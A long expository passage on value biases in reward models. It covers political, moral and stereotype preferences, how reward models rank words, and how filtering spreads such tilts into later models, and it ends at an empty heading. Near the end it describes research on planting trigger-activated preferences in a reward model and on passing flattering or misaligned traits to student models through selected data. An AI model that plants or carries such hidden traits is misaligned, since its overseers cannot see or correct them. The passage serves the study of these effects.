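The matched comparison that reveals a dialect penalty can also reveal a preference for certain moral, social or political content. A systematic preference of this kind is a value bias if the person using the reward model did not choose it. Suppose a user asks for a speech in favour of a tax cut and gets two equally clear, accurate and persuasive answers, one appealing to personal freedom and the other to helping families. If a reward model regularly scores the freedom speeches higher, a developer who keeps the top answer to each prompt will collect speeches about freedom without having asked for them.

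A low score for political or moral content isn't always a sign of bias. A speech with invented statistics deserves a low score whatever its politics, and a developer who wants to remove racist insults from a dataset needs a reward model that penalises them. But content and quality are often correlated. A statement denying that people are warming the climate is both political and false, so a low score could reflect either its politics or its inaccuracy.

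Value biases can come from the preference labels, because annotators reward what they like. They can come from the developer, who decides which datasets to mix and how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. The builder of the LAION-Aesthetics image filter, for instance, weighted its data by his own taste. They can also come from the base model, which learned associations from an enormous amount of text before it was trained on any preference pairs. Auditing a finished reward model can reveal a bias without revealing its source. To separate the sources, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed.

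### Scoring every one-word answer

Most audits score answers that the researchers picked in advance, so they can find only the biases the researchers thought of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by using exhaustive token search. They took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the answers by score. There were about 256,000 answers for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for models built on Llama 3, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. The prompt offset cancels because all the answers share one prompt, and ranks can be compared between models.

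The study tested ten open reward models that ranked high on RewardBench. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. The Llama model scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" high.

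The bottom of the Gemma-based model's list was mostly slurs and words for violence, and the bottom of the Llama-based model's list was mostly code fragments. But "blacks" was also near the bottom of the first list, and "homosexuals" was near the bottom of the second. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training is the cause. If words for minority groups appear mainly in rejected answers, a reward model may learn to penalise the words themselves.

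One-word answers make this hard to judge, because neither word is a natural reply to the question. "Pathologist" got exactly the same score as "blacks". A comparison with people gives somewhat better evidence. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million votes from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts to rank higher. The site's users ranked "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

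Some odd rankings do not reflect a value. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first among the website's items, but the top item was "Sports bra" for another model and "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for ArmoRM. On average, a reward model ordered about 65% of item pairs the same way as the website's users, and two reward models ordered about 78% the same way as each other.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing and in seven when it asked for the "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which explains part of the effect for "best". When the team controlled for how positive each word was, frequency raised the score in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". A preference for common words would be expected if reward models keep some of the base model's tendency to predict common words.

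The team also tested what makes two reward models rank the tokens alike. Models that shared a base model tended to have more similar rankings, but having similar places on RewardBench was a much stronger predictor, and sharing a base model added only a little predictive power beyond that. With only ten models from five developers, this was weak evidence that the base model matters, and a controlled test was needed.

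### Agency, communion and the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by largely the same team, provides that test. It begins with the same ten reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. Three of the five developers had used both bases, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to come only from individual developers' habits.

The paper measures how reward models rank two kinds of words that psychologists had already catalogued. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. The team wrote 27 positive prompts by combining three adjectives (such as "best" and "greatest"), three scopes (such as "ever" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for one word. They built 27 negative prompts about the worst thing in the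 same way. For each model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words in each category.

On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On negative prompts, both differences reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) were 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks were normally distributed, a rank drawn at random from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families' ranks overlap a great deal.

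Both model families had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore favour agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based ones.

The reversal on negative prompts suggests that the models respond to what the words mean as answers. The same check gave mixed results for a second word list, which covers five moral themes. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative prompts, the difference reversed for care, as expected, but stayed the same for authority, loyalty and sanctity. A model that ranks authority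 words higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing may give those words high scores whatever the prompt.

To trace the difference back, the team compared two language models that developers build reward models from, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They measured the probabilities each model gives to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, before any reward model training.

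The team then searched the whole shared vocabulary for the tokens on which two language models differ most. The obvious measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, as in the reward implicit in a DPO-trained model. But this gives huge values to junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives "freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 50%, the score is 0.48. If the probabilities of a junk token are one in a trillion and one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, over four times that for "freedom", but the weighted score is practically zero.

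With the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 combinations of Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

### How much preference data it takes

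These results don't show whether ordinary preference training would remove the difference. To test this, the team trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. One pair of models learned from the roughly 77,000 preference pairs in Skywork's cleaned dataset. Others learned from between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

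In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then held steady. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered those for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy". The labels moved both models toward the same scores, but neither fully reached them. The amount of data mattered more than its source, which made little difference. The paper estimates that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to overcome the difference between these two base models.

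That figure should not be treated as a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B had an even stronger preference for communion words than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not shrink during the Skywork run, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs. The gap was also large between two published reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, that had been trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developer used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. This method may also preserve the base model's preferences, but no controlled run has tested that explanation. The widely used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 was trained on fewer than 100,000 pairs.

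The main weakness of all this evidence is that nobody uses a reward model to score one-word answers. Such answers are unlike the chat replies in the training data, and a preference for the word "freedom" might have no effect on the scores of two full paragraphs about housing policy. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers by repeatedly swapping tokens in a string to raise its score. The results had similar themes, such as love and the subjectivity of the question, but many were ungrammatical strings that no chatbot would write. The controlled runs do show that identical labels can produce reward models with different preferences, but the size of the difference on ordinary answers has yet to be measured.

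### Whose opinions the scores match

Opinion surveys offer a test with complete questions and answers. Elle used 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, and compared seven reward models with 60 groups of respondents, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. The reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle turned the scores into a distribution of opinions with the same formula as soft best-of-n, taking λ as 1. She then measured how far this distribution was from the answers a group had given. With N answers on an ordered scale, the alignment on one question is

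1 − W/(N − 1),

where W is the average number of steps along the scale by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Averaging over all the questions gives a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose the scores for four answers are 2, 1, 0 and −1. They become shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If a group's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the alignment is 0.84.

The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also closely matched people with incomes below $30,000 and those who chose "Other" as their political party. They matched people with strongly liberal or strongly conservative views less well, along with some religious groups. The overall match depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order was most consistent for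 income (0.91) and almost random for US citizenship (0.05).

A weakness in the method could produce some of this pattern. In the example above, a reward model that gave the four answers nearly identical scores would assign each about 25%. Its alignment with the group would be 0.83, almost the same as before, even though its scores would barely favor any answer. When a group's members disagree with one another, their answers are close to an even split, so any model with small score gaps can look as if it represents them well. Groups with strong shared views, such as people at either political extreme, would look badly represented. Comparing each group's answers with an even split would show how much of the ranking comes from this weakness.

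### Left-leaning statements

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found that three open reward models all gave left-leaning political statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones. The test used 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one calls for less regulation to promote innovation and growth. The lean was stronger in the larger models, but those models also differed in their training data.

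Fulay and colleagues tested whether subjective human preferences caused the left-leaning bias by training reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They used four datasets, covering scientific facts, Wikipedia facts, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge, and three sizes of the open language model Pythia. They found very little political content in the datasets and removed it before training. The resulting models still favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases.

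The lean varied by topic. The table combines the overall lean with each topic's adjustment from the team's regression. Each number is how much higher the right-leaning statements scored than the left-leaning ones, so a negative number indicates a left lean. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within each column can be compared.

| Topic | Open reward models | Models trained on true and false statements |
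|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The leftward lean on climate change could be partly justified if the right-leaning statements deny established science. That explanation doesn't work for labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values. Tone might also contribute. In a pair about clean energy, the left-leaning statement promises jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one complains of distorted markets and wasted money. A reward model that favoured optimistic statements would pick the first for reasons unrelated to politics. The team asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to match the statements in style and length, but acknowledges that their style may still differ systematically.

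Fulay and colleagues also tested whether simple word patterns could explain the political lean in the models trained on facts. A basic classifier that used only short sequences of words showed a similar lean for the everyday facts, but no clear relationship for the other three datasets. They do not settle on a cause. The base model is a plausible one, since the labels had almost nothing to do with politics, but the experiment used only Pythia and so could not compare different base models.

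A reward model could easily match Southerners' survey answers better than those of other groups and still favour left-leaning statements. Elle's surveys cover science, personal relationships and many other subjects on which the parties may not differ much. If a model gave the left-leaning answer to 50 partisan questions and matched Southern opinion on the other 443, its average alignment with the South would still be high. Living in the South or having little formal education is also not the same as holding a particular political position.

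The two studies also score different kinds of text. Fulay and colleagues scored statements that argue for a position. Elle scored survey options such as "A very good thing", which have no political meaning without the question. The earlier test with translated summaries suggested that an OpenAssistant reward model's scores depended little on the prompt, and three of Elle's seven models came from that project. Such a model might score "A very good thing" above the other options whatever the question was. Only one reward model, UltraRM-13B, appears in both studies. A proper comparison would require running both tests on the same models and limiting the survey to partisan questions.

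### Stereotypes that cancel in the average

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models on stereotypes with StereoSet, a dataset in which each item has an opening sentence and possible continuations. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", the stereotypical continuation says he came to the country illegally, and the anti-stereotypical one says he is a legal citizen. A model without a preference would score the anti-stereotypical continuation higher about half the time. The table converts the paper's log-odds into percentages:

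| Reward model | All 2,123 pairs | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 49% | 36% | 42% | 57% | 60% |
| ArmoRM | 46% | 33% | 39% | 54% | 54% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 47% | 37% | 39% | 56% | 56% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 59% | 48% | 52% | 67% | 67% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 45% | 36% | 40% | 50% | 58% |

Skywork's model looks almost perfectly neutral overall, but only because its preference for stereotypes about gender and profession cancels its preference against stereotypes about race and religion. A developer filtering short stories about nurses and engineers would therefore get the gender and profession biases with little to offset them. The results for religion are less certain because that category has only 78 pairs.

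The same pattern appeared in a larger group of 16 reward models. Twelve significantly favoured gender stereotypes and twelve favoured occupational ones, while none significantly favoured anti-stereotypes in either category. For race, seven favoured stereotypes and seven favoured anti-stereotypes. One possible reason is that annotators and developers have paid more attention to racial and religious stereotypes than to those about gender or occupation.

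Reward models that avoid stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text. Given a stereotypical continuation that fitted the opening sentence and an unrelated sentence, four of the five models chose the stereotypical one in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which avoided stereotypes best, chose the unrelated sentence 56% of the time. OffsetBias-8B, trained on data designed to remove biases, did so 69% of the time. Both would look like good choices for best-of-n if judged by their average stereotype avoidance, but they could reject relevant answers.

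### Two gender tests and a leaderboard

A second dataset, WinoGender, pairs sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In one pair, a technician tells a customer that "he" or "she" could pay with cash. Skywork's model scored the female version higher in 27% of 240 pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B did so in 65%. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B was close to even at 47%, although it shares a Llama 3.1 base and most of its preference data with Skywork's model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the direction of this preference depends largely on the individual training run.

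ArmoRM was the most balanced of the five on WinoGender, at 51%, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. WinoGender measures whether a model prefers "he" or "she" in general, while StereoSet measures whether it prefers text that fits a stereotype. A model that favoured female nurses and male engineers could therefore be balanced on WinoGender and biased on StereoSet. But ArmoRM's average gap for each occupation was only 0.002, so its WinoGender result probably comes more from insensitivity to the pronoun than from opposite preferences cancelling out. Across the 16 reward models, the strength of bias on one test correlated only weakly with its strength on the other, and the correlation was statistically uncertain.

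RewardBench scores are a better guide to some of these biases than to others. Across 24 models, the scores correlated at 0.80 with average accuracy on tests of safety, moral norms and ethics, at 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes and at 0.52 with avoiding religious ones. The correlation was −0.37 for gender stereotypes, which was not statistically significant, and close to zero for the WinoGender preference.

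Even the correlations for race and religion come from differences between families of base models. They disappear within a family, so switching from one Llama-based model to a higher-ranked one probably would not reduce racial stereotyping. The choice of base model can matter in other ways too. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-based model scored higher on RewardBench than its 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, but it chose the action that followed a social norm 65% of the time, compared with 91% for the smaller model.

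### How stable the values are

If a preference deserves to be called a value, it should survive a harmless change in the prompt. StereoSet and WinoGender normally give the reward model an opening sentence without any instruction, which is unlike an ordinary chat. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore repeated the tests with a request to continue the text or complete the sentence. These are the shares of WinoGender pairs in which the female version scored higher:

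| Reward model | Without an instruction | With an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 27% | 39% |
| ArmoRM | 51% | 41% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 47% | 53% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 64% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 65% | 70% |

The instruction changed 9% to 32% of the decisions, depending on the model. ArmoRM went from balanced to favouring men. Even without a new prompt, 2% to 20% of the WinoGender decisions changed when the researchers rescored identical text in batches of a different size, which slightly alters the rounding of numbers inside the network. Small differences on this test therefore mean very little.

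The preferences on StereoSet were more stable. The instruction changed 13% to 23% of decisions, but clear gender, profession and race preferences kept the same direction. Overall results were less reliable. With the instruction, InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the anti-stereotypical continuation 45% of the time, down from 59%, and irrelevant sentences 13% of the time, down from 56%. Its original preference for anti-stereotypical continuations seems to have been partly caused by an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

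A poor prompt can also make a reward model look immoral. In one ethics test, the prompt asked whether an action was morally acceptable, but the response being scored only described the action. On properly matched pairs, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored the acceptable action higher only 39% of the time. This rose to 99.6% when the prompt instead asked for a description of an acceptable action, so that a description was a sensible reply.

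By this standard, the difference between Llama and Gemma on agency and communion is among the better-supported findings. It held across 54 prompts, though these were all close variants of one question. It also reversed when the question was reversed, and appeared again in reward models trained from scratch on the same data. The evidence on survey opinions is weaker, because Elle checked the effect of formatting on only one of the 493 questions. She found no significant change in the ranking of the answers to that question, but this is little evidence about the other 492.

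Elle tried to change reward models' opinions by adding a description of a person to the prompt, or by telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group, and compared the scores with that group's real answers. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without the added text. A direct request for another point of view may therefore hardly affect the scores, even though a change in formatting can shift them by accident.

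A test of a reward model's value biases should therefore use the prompt format of the actual job. By a standard calculation, about 100 matched pairs in a category are usually enough to detect a preference as strong as the one Skywork's model has for gender stereotypes. Scoring the same pairs in a second format would show how much the preference depends on the format.

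## How those values pass into later datasets and models

Suppose a developer filters a dataset with a reward model that favours appeals to freedom, then publishes what remains. A second developer trains a chatbot on it, and a third has that chatbot write new training data. The third developer may never have heard of the reward model, yet its preference could still shape their data. The argument that value biases spread silently in this way has four premises:

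1. The scorer carries values that its user did not choose.
2. Selecting by its scores makes content with those values more common.
3. A model trained on the selected data keeps the tilt.
4. Later users cannot see where the tilt came from.

Audits of open reward models support the claim about unchosen values, at least for some models and traits. People usually pick a reward model for its benchmark rank or popularity, so picking one doesn't mean they chose its values. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that many biases follow from developers' decisions in complicated ways, and that some may stay hidden without careful measurement. Users are unlikely to have chosen a preference that the developer hasn't noticed.

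### How far selection shifts the data

Suppose half the answers in a dataset have some trait, and a filter keeps answers with the trait 1.5 times as often as answers without it. If p is the trait's share before filtering, its share afterwards is

1.5p / (1.5p + 1 − p),

which takes it from 50% to 60%.

A small bias can produce a ratio of 1.5. In the earlier dialect example, a penalty of half a standard deviation led a filter to keep 69% of the standard answers and 50% of the dialect ones, a ratio of 1.4. The same bias skews the data more when the filter is stricter. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 would leave 6.7% of the standard answers and 2.3% of the dialect ones, a ratio of 2.9.

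Many biases may be too small to matter much. With a penalty of a tenth of a standard deviation and a threshold of 0, the ratio is only 1.08, and the trait's share rises from 50% to 52%. Selection also can't change the trait's share when the candidate answers don't differ in the trait, as with most solutions to a calculus problem.

*BiasReducer* (2026) provides a direct test by editing reward models to remove known biases, such as preferences for wordy or flattering answers, and comparing the results. Across five reward models, one version of the method raised accuracy on three benchmarks of such biases by 6 to 16 points. In best-of-n selection with a Mistral-7B reward model, the edited version chose less wordy and less flattering answers than the original, with similar quality, so the original's biases had been affecting which answers it chose. Wordiness and flattery are not political or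 moral values, but selection should work the same way on any trait that affects the score.

### What the trained model keeps

The same researchers also used each version of the reward model to train two small policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning. The edited version again produced less wordy and less flattering policies, so some of the reward model's bias reaches the models trained on its scores.

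It is less certain how much of a reward model's preferences later models pick up. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted a preference in a reward model so that it scored a certain kind of answer higher when an accompanying document contained a trigger. On two datasets, the trigger raised the reward model's score for such answers by an average of 0.48 and 0.53. The corresponding figures for the trained policy were only 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% to 23% as large. The paper attributes the drop to the RLHF penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point. The percentages are only a rough guide because they depend on the scale of the reward model's scores. They also come from reinforcement learning, and a model trained to imitate filtered answers, without such a penalty, may keep more of the preference.

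Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, examined whether a chatbot shared the preferences of the open reward model used to train it. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which one has the best flag. The Starling 7B reward model scored answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it rated 99.4% of the other countries below the United States. For the roughly 20 countries in Gallup's polls of Americans, its ranking correlated at 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll.

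The chatbot, Starling LM, did not seem to share these preferences. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries by the probability each chatbot assigned to the same answers. Starling LM's ranking had little in common with the reward model's and closely resembled those of other chatbots built on Mistral, its base model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects missing from the policy's training prompts. Part of the mismatch could come from the method, because the probability of a sentence also depends on how common the country's name is. But the conclusion is plausible, and it should hold for filters too, since filtering a dataset that never mentions countries can't change the opinions it expresses about them.

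Alignment (fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training) changed the opinions expressed in the models' answers. Ryan and colleagues compared chatbots with their base models on 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Every base model's answers agreed more with Nigerians' answers than with Americans', and alignment reversed this in every case. Llama 2's agreement with Nigerians was 2.5 points higher than its agreement with Americans before alignment and 3.5 points lower afterward. Agreement with Americans also rose relative to agreement with people in Jordan and China, but not relative to agreement with people in Germany or Australia.

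The scorers may not be the main cause. In another test, models had to name the secret word from transcripts of a word-guessing game. Accuracy differed by only about one point between speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English before alignment, and by as much as 17 points afterwards. Most of this gap appeared when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. For one Mistral model, this step raised accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. The study used published models instead of controlled training runs, so it can't show which data caused the change.

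Later training may overwrite the tilt, particularly if the later dataset is large and comes from other sources. But *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that a difference in preferences between two base models remained after training on 77,000 preference pairs. That difference came from pretraining, which uses far more text than a filtered fine-tuning set, so a tilt from a filter may be easier to remove.

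### Repeated filtering

The effect can grow if each generation of models writes the data for the next. In the example with a ratio of 1.5, suppose a new model reproduces the filtered share of 60% and a developer filters its answers in the same way. The share then rises to 69%, and to 77% after a third round, because each round multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.5.

The result depends heavily on how much each model learns from the filtered data and what else goes into its training set:

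| Assumption | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model reproduces the filtered share | 60% | 69% | 77% | 98% |
| Each model moves a fifth of the way from the old share to the filtered share | 52% | 54% | 56% | 69% |
| Half of each training set is the original, unfiltered data | 55% | 57% | 58% | 59% |

The figure of a fifth is close to the proportion that reached the policy in *Behavioral Canaries*. Mixing in original data works better over many rounds, because it keeps pulling the share back towards 50%. In all three rows, every filter is assumed to favour answers with the trait. A filter that favoured answers without the trait by the same ratio would exactly cancel the effect of one round.

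Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give a general theory of this process. A model generates K outputs, and someone picks one with the probabilities used in soft best-of-n, so an output's chance is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The next model learns from the picks. When K is very large, the probability of an output x changes from pₜ(x) to

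pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the current model's outputs).

The 1.5 example is a special case where the trait adds log 1.5, or about 0.41, to the reward. Ferbach and colleagues also show that t rounds of this process give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the original model. Each round in effect loosens that penalty, even though nobody trains on the reward directly.

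If the process continues forever with only selected outputs, the average of e^r rises to its maximum and the variation in reward disappears. The model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs that the original model could produce. Each round raises the average of e^r by an amount at least proportional to the current variance of e^r, so the mix of outputs changes quickly while high-reward and low-reward outputs are both common, and slowly once most outputs have similar rewards.

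These results assume that each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly, that the same reward governs every round, and that the reward has an upper limit which the first model can already reach or come close to. In practice, developers change scorers, add new human text and train models that learn imperfectly. The theory therefore shows the direction in which repeated selection pushes models, but not how far real models will go.

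Ferbach and colleagues also analyse training sets that mix selected outputs with original data. The average of e^r still rises, so the original data limits the tilt without removing it. They prove that the model's drift is limited when there are fewer than 1/(K − 1) selected outputs for every original example. With four outputs to choose from (K = 4), as in many image generators, selected outputs must make up less than a quarter of the training set. The proof does not cover larger shares, although the drift may still be limited in practice.

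An experiment tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 images and learned from 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was a separate classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an airplane, the model came to produce almost only airplanes.

A second experiment is closer to ordinary filtering. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class, which doesn't favour any class on purpose. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more unequal with each round. A developer who filtered this way just to get clear pictures would also have changed what the pictures showed. When selected images made up a third of the training data and real images the rest, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average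 reward still rose before levelling off.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with simulated attacks on the selections, some random and some computed with a gradient-based method. Real data again pulled the model back towards the original mix, but a limited amount was not enough to protect it from the attacks.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

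In all these examples, a reader could in principle see the trait in the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that models can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud's team told a teacher model that it was obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

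Kim and Choi (2026) report in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that the effect persisted after Cloud and colleagues filtered the data. A language model asked to identify the trait from the number sequences did little better than chance. But the teacher model wrote the data, and the filtering was meant to remove the trait, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward model passes on its values by selecting text that others wrote.

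The 2026 paper on LoRA also disputes how general the effect is. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight new tasks, but it also used LoRA, so it doesn't resolve the objection. The results that Cloud and colleagues got with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't resolve it either, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

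Three later experiments tested selection or scoring instead. The first used logit-linear selection, a method Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026. The method starts with an existing set of preference pairs and a prompt that describes a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. A teacher model rates each pair by how much the prompt increases its preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, and the researchers keep a subset based on these ratings. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate phenomenon from subliminal learning, because the teacher selects the data without writing any of it.

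*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the method to a public preference dataset, Tulu 2.5, with every answer cut to 20 tokens. Students trained by DPO on the selected pairs became more flattering or more misaligned, depending on the prompt, than students trained on random pairs. The effect appeared in several student models, whereas ordinary subliminal learning depends more on the teacher and student being alike. This is the clearest evidence that selection alone can pass on a trait. An ordinary reward model filter would probably have a weaker effect, because its user is trying to choose good answers, while the researchers chose pairs specifically for the trait.

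The selection rule in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is closer to an ordinary filter. The photographs and their human-written captions stayed fixed, and a curator model with a certain preference chose among near-identical images. It selected them by the probability it assigned to the caption given each image, a general measure with no explicit reference to the preference. Students trained on the chosen images still acquired the preference. They then acted as generators, writing captions that passed it on to a second generation.

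Kim and Choi made an LLM judge prefer one animal, then had it score invented syllables or numbers written by a student model. Reinforcement learning on these scores moved the student's own preference towards that animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred another. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the difference between the judges' scores. They also detected no transfer when they gave judges the same preference using other data or built them on another model, because these judges favoured different strings.

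That last result makes a hidden effect less likely for open reward models, which people often use with policies from other model families. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) uses the same Qwen model as judge and student because Cloud and colleagues had found stronger effects with matching models. None of these experiments tested a conventional reward model such as ArmoRM. But silent propagation doesn't require a hidden effect. If a filter keeps too many speeches about freedom, a student model can learn that preference by training on them.

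### How Apertus divided its prompts

Apertus is a family of open language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. The first version, from September 2025, comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its developers used one scorer for ordinary topics and another for controversial ones. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*. Existing reward models judge qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developers considered uncontroversial for most topics. But those models generally don't reflect the values of a particular population, and people's preferences can differ substantially between countries.

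The team used the language model Qwen3-32B to label each prompt as ideologically controversial or not. Ordinary prompts tend to be technical, factual or mathematical questions with one correct answer regardless of ideology. Answers to controversial prompts depend on ideology, and often none is neutral. After adding more value-laden prompts from two other collections, the team had 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones.

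For the ordinary prompts, five Llama and Qwen models wrote answers, and so did Apertus itself. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked highly on benchmarks in mid-2025, scored them all. For each prompt, the team kept one answer that scored higher than all ten of Apertus's own, and one that scored below most of them. The training method then replaced each score with a rank:

quantile reward = share of Apertus's ten answers that score no higher than this one.

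A prompt offset can't affect this number, but a value bias can, because it changes the order of the answers.

For the controversial prompts, the team wrote the Swiss AI Charter, a set of 11 principles such as preventing harm and keeping humans in control. The charter draws on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, agreement among those with an opinion averaged 97% across the principles. The team then had Qwen3-32B use the charter to grade each answer from 1 to 9 and compare the five best answers in pairs.

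This replaced Skywork's unknown values with published principles, but a principle about resolving value conflicts still leaves much of the decision to the judge. The survey showed that people liked the principles, but it did not show that they would have agreed with Qwen3-32B's grades. The team tested the judge on answers that the same model had made progressively worse, which shows whether it can detect declining quality but not whether it treats political positions even-handedly.

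Value bias could also remain in the prompts classified as ordinary. The classifier matched 73% of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities, who were unanimous on only 52% of the prompts. The overall accuracy doesn't show how many controversial prompts ended up in the ordinary set. If they made up 5% of that set, Skywork's model scored about 19,000 of them, a quarter as many as the controversial set contains.

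Even perfect sorting would leave some bias, because a prompt doesn't have to be controversial for its answers to express values. A request for a short story about a nurse and an engineer would probably count as ordinary, but the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 favoured gender stereotypes when Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested it. The model Apertus used was trained on far more data, 26 million preference pairs, and may behave differently. Sorting the prompts was still a sensible precaution, because it kept the reward model from scoring many of the questions where its values would matter most.

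### What changed in Apertus 1.5

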